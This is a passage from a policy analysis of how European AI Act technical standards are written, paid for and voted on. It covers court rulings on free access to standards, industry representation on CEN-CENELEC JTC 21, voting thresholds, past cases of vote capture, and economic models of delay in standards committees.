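In the first major case, an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The builder sued, and the dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the standard. The European court could answer only if the standard was part of EU law, and in 2016 it ruled that the standard was. Kanevskaia explains that the judges looked at the standard's legal effects and did not consider its private authorship decisive.

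It seems odd that citizens should have to buy a standard that is part of the law. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four CEN standards connected with EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, to protect CEN's commercial interests. The EU's lower court, the General Court, sided with the Commission in 2021. On appeal, Advocate General Medina, who gave the higher court an independent opinion, argued that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection.

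The Court of Justice decided the appeal on 5 March 2024. It did not go as far as Medina, but it ordered a different result: there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

- The rule of law requires that people can freely read EU law.
- Harmonised standards form part of that law, and can specify people's rights and duties.
- Companies may in theory prove compliance some other way, but the cost and administrative difficulty often make this unrealistic.
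- The public interest in access therefore overrides the commercial exception on which the Commission had relied.

The judgment did not decide who should publish harmonised standards or who should make up for lost sales. It also left copyright in the standards intact, which CEN and CENELEC welcomed in a statement that appears in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). They stressed that copyright could still limit what a person does with a copy obtained from the Commission. Someone who can read a standard for free may therefore not be allowed to republish it.

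The non-profits' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system. Fortuna's *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding* also quotes Michael Veale of University College London as saying that a full set of the standards a law refers to can cost hundreds of euros. For the AI Act, EN 18286 and the draft of prEN 18228 already cost €323.20 together from DIN. Veale added that free access would not open up the drafting, since a small group of experts was still writing AI standards on fundamental rights behind closed doors. He is right, and closed drafting may affect how strict the standards are more than their price does. Free access lets a trade union check what a finished standard requires of the Lyon company, but by then the union can no longer change it.

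### ISO and IEC against the Commission

On 27 September 2024 the Commission granted access to international standards that belong to ISO and IEC, in response to requests for documents. The two bodies sued on 6 December, asking the General Court to annul the decision, according to the official notice of case T-631/24, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025).

They mainly argue that the March judgment covered only harmonised standards, and that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest also required it to release international ones. They say that disclosure would "seriously undermine" their commercial interests, and that World Trade Organization agreements on intellectual property and technical barriers to trade count against it. They also object that the Commission did not consult them or pay them compensation, and that it would give copies to anyone in the world, including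 people not subject to EU law.

The last objection explains much of their alarm. CEN can adopt an ISO text whole, so a harmonised standard may contain nearly the same text that ISO's members sell in Japan or Canada. If a Canadian buyer can get that text free from the EU, one European citation could damage sales everywhere. ISO and IEC would then have a reason to keep their texts out of EU law, and European committees would have to write more standards themselves.

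For companies, this would mean more differences between European and international requirements. CEN and CENELEC say one strength of their system is that its standards are largely identical to international ones. The requirements could become stricter or weaker, because a committee that cannot borrow an ISO text is free to write something stricter but also has to do more of the work itself, possibly in a hurry. The AI Act standards do not yet show such an effect, because the Commission would have had the same objections to ISO/IEC 42001 if ISO gave the text away.

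### Do sales keep the drafting neutral?

Standards bodies defend their income as a source of independence. DIN says its broad funding lets it work independently for the common good. This argument has some merit, because a sponsor that pays for the secretariat can threaten to withdraw unless a committee drops a clause, while thousands of customers who each pay €173.40 cannot.

The alternatives to selling standards have their own problems. ETSI can afford to give its standards away partly because its members, many of them companies, pay high fees. Kanevskaia warns that if CEN did the same, higher fees might discourage non-commercial groups, which are already under-represented. France and the Netherlands have used public money to buy out some national standards that their laws refer to, and the Commission could do the same for harmonised standards. That would give the Commission more influence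 over standards bodies, whose independence from it is part of the system's justification. But the change might be small, because a harmonised standard already needs the Commission's request and approval.

The defence of document sales has two weaknesses. Sales pay for a committee's secretary, meetings, consultation and editing, but not for the experts' time. A secretary with a secure salary can run a fair meeting, but cannot make a company's engineer argue against the company. Document sales are also a small share of BSI's income, so an argument for them has little bearing on its much larger certification business.

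IEC puts free access to standards first on its list of risks, which also includes finding money beyond "dues, sales, and current services". It had record income in 2025 but spent even more, largely on digital projects, and its reserves have fallen from CHF 49.2 million in 2021 to CHF 39.7 million. Over the same period, income from sales and royalties grew by 19%, while income from operating the conformity assessment systems grew by 62%. If free access reduces sales, certification is the obvious place for IEC to look for more money, and it would then gain more from requirements for repeat checks.

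## Who sits on the committees, and who pays them to be there?

Standards bodies do not pay the experts who write their texts, so the funding comes from employers, consultants' clients, universities, foundations and, for a few groups, the EU budget. If the source of funding affects how strict a standard is, it matters how many of JTC 21's experts work for companies that will have to follow its standards. Two counts from early 2025 produced opposite results.

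### Two counts of JTC 21

*Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, found 143 people linked to JTC 21. The watchdog searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles, then added those whom other users' posts or online biographies linked to it.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
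| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%.

The second count comes from a questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC chairs. The task group sent it out on 14 March 2025 and, according to ETUC (2025), closed it on 31 March. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in the results.

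Neither count covers the whole committee. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57. The search probably overstates the share of consultants, because they, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to think that some kinds of member report their membership more readily than others.

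The questionnaire results may be off in the other direction. The Commission gives no response rate and no separate figures for the four groups it combines. In September 2025, ETUC promised in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to publish a synthesis of the results in the next issue. The November issue had none, and in December ETUC listed the topics of the questions but gave no figures.

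Experts who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Suppose JTC 21 had 110 experts from companies and consultancies and 90 others. If a third of the company and consultancy experts answered and half of the others did, the others would make up 55% of respondents but only 45% of the committee.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that most of the committee's members came from industry. This can only have been an impression, because the Commission had no statistics and the membership list it could see does not give employers. Still, the committee's membership probably changed little in the two months before the questionnaire.

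Much of the gap could come from how the consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counts all 24 as corporate. Counting them as independent would lower the corporate share of the same 143 people from 55% to 38%, and reclassifying seven would be enough to end the corporate majority. It is not public how the consultants who answered the questionnaire classified themselves.

A consultant on a committee may be independent or may represent a company. A self-employed specialist in data quality, for example, may have no client with an interest in the draft. But some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Consultants also benefit from complicated standards, which make it easier to sell help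 with compliance.

The "industry" category is just as mixed. Its 54 company representatives include two from DEKRA, a German testing and certification firm, which could earn fees from outside checks that a software company would rather avoid.

### The national committees

The evidence is better for the national committees, because a few national standards bodies publish their committees' membership. These "mirror committees" decide their country's position on JTC 21's drafts. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts their combined membership at over 1,000 experts, compared with more than 300 in JTC 21.

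Corporate Europe Observatory went through three of the lists:

- In France, more than half of the members come from industry, 18% are academics or researchers and 4% come from civil society.
- In the UK, more than half of the 89 members come from industry, a fifth are academics and two people come from civil society.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 come from industry, and the list has more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

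Industry has a majority in all three countries. These counts come from published membership lists, not from LinkedIn or questionnaire responses, though three countries that publish their lists are not a random sample. So even if the committee's own count of JTC 21 is right, companies may still outnumber everyone else on the national committees where countries settle their positions.

### What a head count misses

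An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, who employs those five matters much more than whether industry makes up 45% or 55% of the listed members.

Experienced companies have an advantage at this stage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says a draft often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it, while a union has no such document to submit. The closer the standard stays to the company's policy, the less the company has to change.

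ETUC reported that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish its six most delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to save time, but it gave more influence to people whose employers had already paid for them to take part.

A large company can also appear in several delegations, because it can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon, whereas most European companies had one representative. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar views, which looked like consensus until others learned that "they all have the same line manager". That may be an extreme case, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation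 BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same company. Other members may not notice that experts share an employer, because the committee's online platform does not list employers.

### Who holds the key posts

Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, but can influence how the committee reaches it and how firmly the delegation defends it.

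Microsoft also hosted JTC 21's plenary meeting in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting the meetings and choose the venues, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Sponsoring a meeting is weak evidence that a company influenced a clause.

Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small and medium-sized firms, holds the most important post for the standards discussed so far. It convenes Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The convenor runs the discussion and judges whether the group has reached consensus. ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023, and the consumer group ANEC recently became co-chair.

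This is evidence against the idea that a few technology giants run the whole committee. But it does not make the drafting of EN 18286 and prEN 18228 neutral, because SBS represents businesses, and many small AI providers will have to comply with both standards. Those providers have good reason to want requirements that are short, clear and cheap to meet.

### What it costs to take part

A committee seat is cheap, at least at DIN's prices, but the main burden is the time it takes. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC calls it "a full-time job" to consolidate feedback while also taking part in meetings. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels too. Newcomers also have to learn the procedures, and one non-profit's expert needed nine months to get access to the documents.

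EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of groups that could not otherwise afford it. The European Commission reports these average annual grants, which cover all their work on standards, AI included:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65m | Convenes Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37m | Has experts in all the working groups |
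| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussion |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and is active in several working groups |

The largest grant goes to the organisation that represents businesses and the smallest to ETUC, which represents workers. If an expert costs an illustrative €120,000 a year in salary and travel, ETUC's grant would pay for three people, who would have to cover machinery and protective equipment as well as AI, while Microsoft has at least four people on JTC 21 alone.

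None of these four organisations has a vote. The Commission says the grants cover most of their costs and grew between 2015 and 2023, but acknowledges that the length of the process and a shortage of skills still hinder them.

One way around that is to join the national committees, which do influence votes. ANEC has set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries to prepare for this. The task force's funding is separate from the EU grant, and ETUC credits it to the European AI & Society Fund, which is backed by private foundations. Staff of SaferAI, a non-profit, already attend JTC 21 as members of national delegations.

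Individual experts can also apply for funding from StandICT, an EU-funded programme that offers €2.925 million over two years for all kinds of digital standards. Kilian and colleagues consider this amount far too little.

### SC 42 and IEEE

Less is known about the membership of SC 42, the international AI committee. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find for ISO and IEC came from a 2004 study of ISO standards, which is too old to provide much evidence about AI. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%.

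Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice president of Huawei's research arm was chairing SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA were convening some of its working groups. It could identify an editor for seven international AI standards, and six of those had an editor from a company. People who had worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21 described JTC 21 as more diverse.

The four organisations with EU grants have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and attending would mean paying for a second set of meetings, often on other continents. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could travel to SC 42's plenary in Sydney in October 2025, so they reported on it from the documents. SC 42 seems aware that joining is hard. In 2025 it surveyed its members on how they bring in new participants, after Canada raised the problem.

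European consumers and workers have a stake in this because most of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by May 2025 came from ISO and IEC. A clause that a trade union never had the chance to discuss in SC 42 can therefore reach JTC 21 as finished text.

Comparing the two committees is a poor way to test whether membership affects strictness. JTC 21 has the broader membership and writes more mandatory clauses, but a harmonised standard needs such clauses to give a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 would have had to write them whoever its members were. One expert who sits on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies often kept international standards at the level of recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money".

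IEEE's AI standards committee had published 12 standards by February 2025 and was working on 59 more, according to Kilian and colleagues. In the IEEE groups where people take part in their own name, counting members would raise the same problem as counting the "independents". An engineer may join as an individual while an employer pays for their time, so a list of names would be of little use without employers.

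### What companies say about access

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that build or use AI in Europe. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 employees and included the French model developer Mistral, the German defence company Helsing, and firms in health care, finance, manufacturing and legal services.

Only a small fraction of the providers took an active part in AI standardisation. Most of the small and medium-sized ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly" because they lacked money, staff and knowledge of the process. Several thought the process favoured large corporations, and described the discussions as "one-sided". Some were interested in joining later if they had help, such as working groups for start-ups or a consortium that would let several small firms share the work.

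The proportions come from 23 organisations that agreed to an interview, and may not hold for European companies in general. The authors also have interests in this area. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, Ebel works there, and Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. The paper recommends standards with thresholds, which would bring work to a testing company. But the complaint about access matches what consumer groups and unions report, and their interests are quite different.

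Corporate Europe Observatory expects large companies to produce standards that are too weak, whereas the small firms interviewed expect standards that are too burdensome for them. Both could be right about the same standard. One that required extensive documentation but set no limit on error rates would heavily burden a company of ten people, give a multinational with a compliance department little trouble, and do little for a rejected job applicant.

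### The case for company engineers

The Commission defends the strong presence of industry by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with detailed technical knowledge, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also objects to applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude anyone who provides AI systems.

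Some evidence supports the first argument. ETUC reports that Commission officials at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting blamed the committee's long delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Kilian and colleagues want more engineers from industry because they think writing requirements with thresholds takes deeper technical knowledge than the committees now have. If they are right, a committee with fewer company engineers might produce vaguer standards.

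The Lyon company's engineers would know, for example, which records their software can keep about each ranking and which of its errors they can measure. A committee without such engineers might demand a test that no company can carry out. Firms would then ignore the standard or comply only on paper, and applicants would be no better off.

Some of that expertise exists outside companies, in universities and public laboratories, though someone must pay for their staff's time too. The argument is also stronger for some questions than others. An engineer can explain how to measure the gap between the error rates for men and women, and how many test cases a reliable figure requires. But a union official or an equality lawyer has at least as much to contribute on whether a gap of two percentage points or ten is acceptable.

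## How do voting rules decide what a standard can require?

Suppose JTC 21 chose the stricter figure and limited the gap to two percentage points. The engineer and the union official might both have argued over that limit in the committee, but national standards bodies would cast the votes on the finished text. Under one of the formulas they use, the German, French and Austrian bodies together could block it.

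### Who votes, and what majority they need

In ISO and IEC, each country has one vote. Under the common rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), some countries are participating members of a committee, which must vote and contribute, and others are observers. Every national body may vote on enquiry and final drafts, even if it is neither. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments do not count. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, gave 5 October 2026 as the date when this rulebook would replace the separate ISO and IEC versions.

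CEN and CENELEC take country size into account when counting votes. Under the CEN-CENELEC internal regulations (2026), a CEN draft needs support from at least 55% of the members voting, and the supporting members' countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A CENELEC draft needs a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. The weights range from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. JTC 21 belongs to both organisations, so the example below uses both formulas.

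ETSI lets companies vote on the standards it publishes under its own name. According to its directives (ETSI, 2026), a group with more than €8 billion in turnover from electronic communications has 29 votes, while a small company, a university or a non-profit users' association has 3. Approval requires 71% of the weighted votes cast. For European standards, which countries must adopt nationally, ETSI uses national votes instead.

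IEEE holds individual ballots, in which each person has one vote, and entity ballots, in which each company or other organisation has one. At least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. Under the procedures of IEEE PCIC (2025), a committee for the petroleum and chemical industry, the balloting group must also have a balance of interests, with no single category dominating. In drafting, the committee only has to strive for balance. The categories describe a voter's interest, such as producer or user, so a company's employee and its consultant could fall into different ones.

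### Counting the votes against one clause

Each country votes on the whole text and cannot make a "yes" conditional on a change, so a country that objects to the two-point limit has to either reject the entire standard or accept it with the limit included.

If 30 participating countries and no others vote in an ISO/IEC ballot, eight "no" votes are enough to block the draft, because they make up 27% of the total and break the one-quarter rule. The two-thirds rule alone would require 11. If ten non-participating countries then vote "yes", the eight objectors are only 20% of the total and the draft passes. They would need three more "no" votes to block it. A company that wants a standard approved can therefore benefit from "yes" votes by countries that took no part in writing it.

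The AI Act standards need the approval of the 29 CEN members in the European Economic Area, which are the EU countries plus Norway and Iceland. These countries have about 456 million people, and under CEN's formula, opponents need just under 160 million to block a draft. Germany and France together have 152 million, so they could block a draft if Austria joined them, bringing the total to 161 million. If Spain abstained, Germany and France could block it alone.

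Small countries can also block a draft if enough of them vote against it. Any 14 of the 29 members can do this, because the remaining 15 are only 52% of the membership, too few to approve the draft. The 14 smallest members together have less than a tenth of the population.

Under CENELEC's formula, the same countries have 333 weighted votes, and 97 are needed to block. Germany, France and Austria together have only 68, but with Italy they have exactly 97.

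| Formula, if every eligible country votes | Fewest countries that can block | Number that can block whichever countries they are |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 30 participating countries | 8 | 8 |
| ISO/IEC, with 10 other countries voting "yes" | 11 | 11 |
| CEN, for a standard the EU requested | 3 (such as Germany, France and Austria) | 14 |
| CENELEC, for a standard the EU requested | 4 (such as Germany, France, Italy and Austria) | 15 |

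Three national committees are few enough that a company with branches in all three countries could lobby each one. It would still have to persuade them all, and other companies on those committees might want the limit. The same three countries could also reject a draft because they thought it too weak.

### Why most bargaining ends before the ballot

A draft reaches the ballot only after the committee's chair decides there is consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but consensus does not require unanimity. ETSI's definition is almost identical.

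The definition of consensus gives committee leaders a lot of power. In ISO and IEC, they decide case by case which interests are concerned and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. If it does not, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but may go ahead if they fail. The objector can appeal. When a chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can be enough. In CEN and CENELEC, a majority of the members can settle such doubts, as long as the committee records any sustained opposition.

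Groups without a vote have their best chance to stop a clause before the ballot opens, while the chair is deciding whether the draft has consensus. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) cannot vote against a draft on hiring software, but it can argue that workers are an important part of the interests concerned and that a draft they oppose lacks consensus. The chair may disagree, and once the ballot opens, the argument has no formal weight.

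Countries also have good reasons to settle their differences early. By the time of CEN's formal vote, the text is nearly fixed. The committee can correct obvious editorial errors, but technical changes are possible only in exceptional cases, and other comments wait for the next revision. If the enquiry goes well and the committee accepts no technical changes, it can skip the formal vote, and a 2025 decision allows AI standards to skip it too. A failed enquiry can delay the project by months, and if a second one shows no consensus, the committee has to abandon the project or consider publishing a different type of document.

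Suppose delegates from Germany, France and Austria say at a meeting that their countries could not support a two-point limit. The working group might replace it with a requirement that each provider set its own limit, and all 29 countries might then vote "yes". The voting record would show unanimous support, although the threat of three "no" votes had decided the clause. Comparing the first public draft with the approved text would not reveal the change, because the limit would have been removed before that draft was published.

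Holding out for a better text also causes delay, which the economist Timothy Simcoe has modelled. Some of the bargaining happens outside the committee. While a draft is out for ballot, both rulebooks ban formal discussion of it in official meetings and the sharing of positions through official IT tools, but a company can still telephone a national standards body.

### What applies if no standard passes?

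A high voting threshold makes it hard to replace whatever rules already apply. This weakens requirements if the alternative to a standard is lenient, but can make them stricter if the alternative is strict.

A simple model shows why. Thirty countries vote on a standard's stringency, scored from 0 to 10, and any eight can block. Each country prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. The eighth most lenient country has an ideal of 4, and the eighth strictest has an ideal of 7.

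Without a standard, companies do what they would have done anyway, which scores 2. The country with an ideal of 4 is two points away from that, so it will accept a standard of up to 6. Above 6, it votes "no" along with the seven more lenient countries. The strictest standard that can pass is therefore 6, even if several countries want 9.

Now suppose that if the committee fails, the European Commission will write a common specification that scores 8. The lenient countries would rather have almost any standard than that specification, so they stop objecting. But the country with an ideal of 7 is only one point away from the Commission's version, so it will reject anything below 6, as will the seven stricter countries. The countries and the voting rule haven't changed, but 6 is now the most lenient possible result instead of the strictest.

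The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal made a similar argument in 1978 about votes on public budgets. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more a proposer can get them to accept.

If the vote fails, the Lyon company has only the loose text of the AI Act to follow. It would be unsure what it has to do, but it might well prefer that uncertainty if its software could not meet a two-point limit. A biometrics company has more to lose from a failed vote, because without harmonised standards it must go to a notified body, so it should be more willing to accept a strict clause to get a standard. If companies influence the votes, the high threshold should therefore weaken standards for hiring software more than those for biometrics.

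The same threshold also protects existing strict standards. In CEN and CENELEC, an amendment goes through the same procedure as the original text. Helmet makers who wanted to relax the drop-test limit would need the same majorities that a committee needs to tighten it.

### Three attempts to win a vote

In 1980, steel companies in the United States fought to keep an existing rule in the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many states and cities adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the code approve plastic too. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal also needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

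Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. When Indian Head appealed, the association's board replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not broken them.

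Indian Head sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which US law triples. Allied argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and that the law protects such lobbying. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defence, partly because the association's members included people with an economic incentive to restrain competition. The association now requires at least 180 days of membership before a person can vote at its technical meeting. This prevents last-minute recruiting, but a company can still recruit voters if it starts six months ahead.

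The steel makers' votes kept the code stricter than the expert panel wanted. The jury found that Allied had acted partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. But none of the recruited voters spoke at the meeting, and few had the technical documents needed to follow it, so the vote is poor evidence about whether plastic conduit was dangerous.

At IEEE, the dispute was over a mobile broadband standard called 802.20. Engineers earned individual votes in the working group by attending its meetings, so a company that could afford to send more people could have more votes. In January 2006 the group chose a draft based on technology from Qualcomm and Kyocera. Intel and Motorola appealed, saying they had not had enough time to prepare proposals, and critics accused the chair of favouring Qualcomm.

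On 8 June 2006, IEEE's standards board suspended the group until October after complaints about a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The rules allowed a company to send many engineers but did not allow one interest to dominate. Because participants voted as individuals, it was hard to tell when sending many engineers had become dominance. IEEE put new people in charge, and in July 2007 the group switched to one vote per organisation. IEEE approved the standard in 2008, but other technologies had moved ahead and few people used it.

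No safety requirement was at stake in 802.20, but the weakness it exposed would matter just as much for an AI ethics standard if companies cared enough about the result to pay for the votes. Giving each organisation one vote stops a company from gaining votes by sending more staff, but it also takes the vote away from independent engineers and academics unless an organisation sends them.

Microsoft needed votes in dozens of countries to make Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format used by Word and Excel, an international standard. Some governments had begun to prefer formats with that status, and a rival, OpenDocument, already had it. In 2007 the industry association Ecma put the OOXML text, about 6,000 pages long, through a fast-track procedure at ISO and IEC. The procedure skipped the usual committee drafting and took the text almost directly to a national ballot.

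In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted "yes" on OOXML. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with the vote, and called this a mistake. The Swedish standards body had no rule against joining late, but it annulled the decision because one company had voted twice. The international rules also allowed late joining. About ten countries became participating members shortly before the ballot closed, and most of them voted for OOXML.

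Even so, the ballot failed in September 2007. Only 17 of the 32 participating countries that voted (53%) were in favour, and 18 of the 69 votes overall (26%) were against. With one fewer "no" vote, OOXML would have passed the one-quarter test but still failed the other test.

The defeat forced OOXML's supporters to negotiate. At a meeting in Geneva in February 2008, delegates agreed changes, including a separate "transitional" version for features that existed only to support old documents. Countries could then change their votes. By the end of March, 24 of 32 participating countries were in favour, and OOXML became an international standard. Norway had switched to yes although most of its committee still opposed it. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

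Microsoft lobbied for OOXML, and IBM campaigned against it. The high approval threshold gave objectors enough leverage to improve the text, but it also made a few extra votes very valuable.

Under the 2026 rules, a committee must first agree by a two-thirds vote to consider an outside document for adoption. If the document then fails its enquiry ballot, it can continue only through the regular drafting process. A result like that of September 2007 would therefore end the fast track. But a country can still become a participating member at any time. It can lose that status if it later stops voting, but only after the ballot it joined for has ended.

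### What the EU changed in 2022

The European Commission argued in early 2022 that ETSI's voting system gave some companies too much power over European standards. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which the EU adopted that December, only national standards bodies from the EU and the EEA may decide whether to accept a Commission request for standards, which projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

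ETSI's company members lost the most. *Terms of Reference of the National Standardisation Bodies Group* describes the group that ETSI created to comply. National bodies vote in it, while the Commission and ETSI's board members may only join the discussion. A company with 29 votes on ETSI's own standards has none on a standard that the Commission requested, though it can still help draft it. During the approval process, only national standards organisations and the four organisations with EU grants may submit comments, so the company has to send its objections through a national body.

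In CEN and CENELEC, the Regulation reduced the influence of the five members outside the EEA: the UK, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. It did not reduce companies' voting power there, because companies never voted directly in either body. For ordinary standards, CEN first counts the votes of all 34 members and adopts the draft if it passes. If it fails, CEN counts the EEA members' votes separately and adopts the draft if it passes that count. Countries outside the EEA therefore cannot block a standard that the EEA members support, but their votes can help pass one that the EEA members alone would reject.

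For standards the EU has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* now requires every vote to be counted twice, once for the full membership and once for the EEA members alone. If the EEA members approve a draft, it passes. If they reject it but the full membership approves it, the technical board discusses it, and if the board reaches no consensus, the EEA members decide by another weighted vote.

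This changes the vote on the two-point limit. Germany, France and Austria have only 26% of the population of all 34 countries, so they would need Italy to block the standard if it were an ordinary CEN standard. Because the Commission requested it, the three can block it without Italy. A law meant partly to reduce the power of large companies has thus also reduced the number of large EU countries needed to block a standard, whether strict or weak.

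The British vote now cannot block an AI Act standard or get one approved if the EEA members reject it. If a draft passes only when EEA members' votes are counted alone, non-EEA members that voted against it do not have to adopt it.

The Regulation does not change how a country decides its vote, so a large company can still work through several national committees at once.

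## What does telecom standard-setting show about commercial interests?

The committees that write internet and mobile phone standards publish much more about their work than JTC 21 does. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the technical rules of the internet, keeps its drafts and mailing lists in a public archive. 3GPP, a partnership of telecom standards bodies that includes ETSI, publishes attendance lists for its meetings on mobile standards. ETSI also keeps a register of patents that companies say anyone following a standard must use. Economists have used these records to measure how companies gain influence and how much their rivalry slows the work.

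Most of the standards in these studies exist to make devices work together, so they provide little direct evidence about safety. Mobile standards also contain security requirements, which are more like AI safety requirements, but the evidence on those comes mostly from technical documents and participants' recollections.

### How rivalry slows a committee

The IETF took longer and longer to agree on standards between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was turning from an academic network into a business. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) links the slowdown to this commercialization with a bargaining model and a statistical test. The details below are from Simcoe's 2010 manuscript.

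The model works like this:

1. Each member of a committee backs its own proposal and pays a cost for every round of talks.
2. In each round the members try to improve their proposals. They can discard bad ideas, so no proposal gets worse.
3. The member with the best proposal asks the others to accept it. It can offer each of them a concession, such as a cheap patent licence or a technical change.
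4. If anyone refuses, the talks go to another round. A later agreement is worth less to everyone.

All members benefit from a good standard, but the member whose proposal wins gets an extra benefit, for example because its rivals have to redesign their products. A concession that reduces the winner's payoff by *b* raises the recipient's by only γ*b*, where γ is between 0 and 1. A member accepts a proposal if its payoff from the proposal, plus γ*b*, is at least what it expects from waiting.

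Suppose two firms each expect 10 from waiting, and a proposal of quality *x* gives the loser *x* and the winner *x* + 4. At quality 8, the loser gets 2 less than it expects from waiting. If γ is 1, the winner can make up the difference by giving up 2, which leaves it with 10, so they agree. If γ is one half, the winner has to give up 4, which leaves it with 8, so it would rather wait. With waiting still worth 10 to each firm, they now need a proposal of quality about 8.7 to agree.

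Some waiting is worthwhile in this model because the technology improves. The committee waits too long only if winning brings a private benefit and concessions are inefficient. The extra delay can produce a better standard, as in the example. But Simcoe points out that the standard may not improve if the inefficiency comes from design by committee, when members clutter the text to keep everybody happy.

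Simcoe tested the model on 2,601 drafts from IETF working groups. Commercial interest was measured by the share of organisations on a group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses, which the manuscript calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing groups would be misleading, because difficult technology might both attract companies and take longer. Simcoe therefore used the same groups' non-standards documents, such as experimental ideas and implementation advice, as a control group. These go through the same review, but companies have little reason to fight over them.

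Successful standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, compared with the control group. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Other methods of comparison with the control group gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies had their own products to protect, and was small or absent for standards deeper in the network.

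Standards with university or non-profit authors also took longer, by about five months relative to the control group. Simcoe's explanation is that these authors have less to trade, whereas a company can give way on one standard in return for support on another. The result was weaker and no longer statistically significant when standards were compared within working groups. If the explanation is right, consumer groups and unions on an AI committee may have the same problem.

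This is good evidence that commercial rivalry causes delay, but the study does not measure whether rivalry lowers quality. Earlier drafts of the paper found that slower standards were cited more often, but important standards may attract both longer arguments and more citations. Email addresses are also only a rough indication of what participants want.

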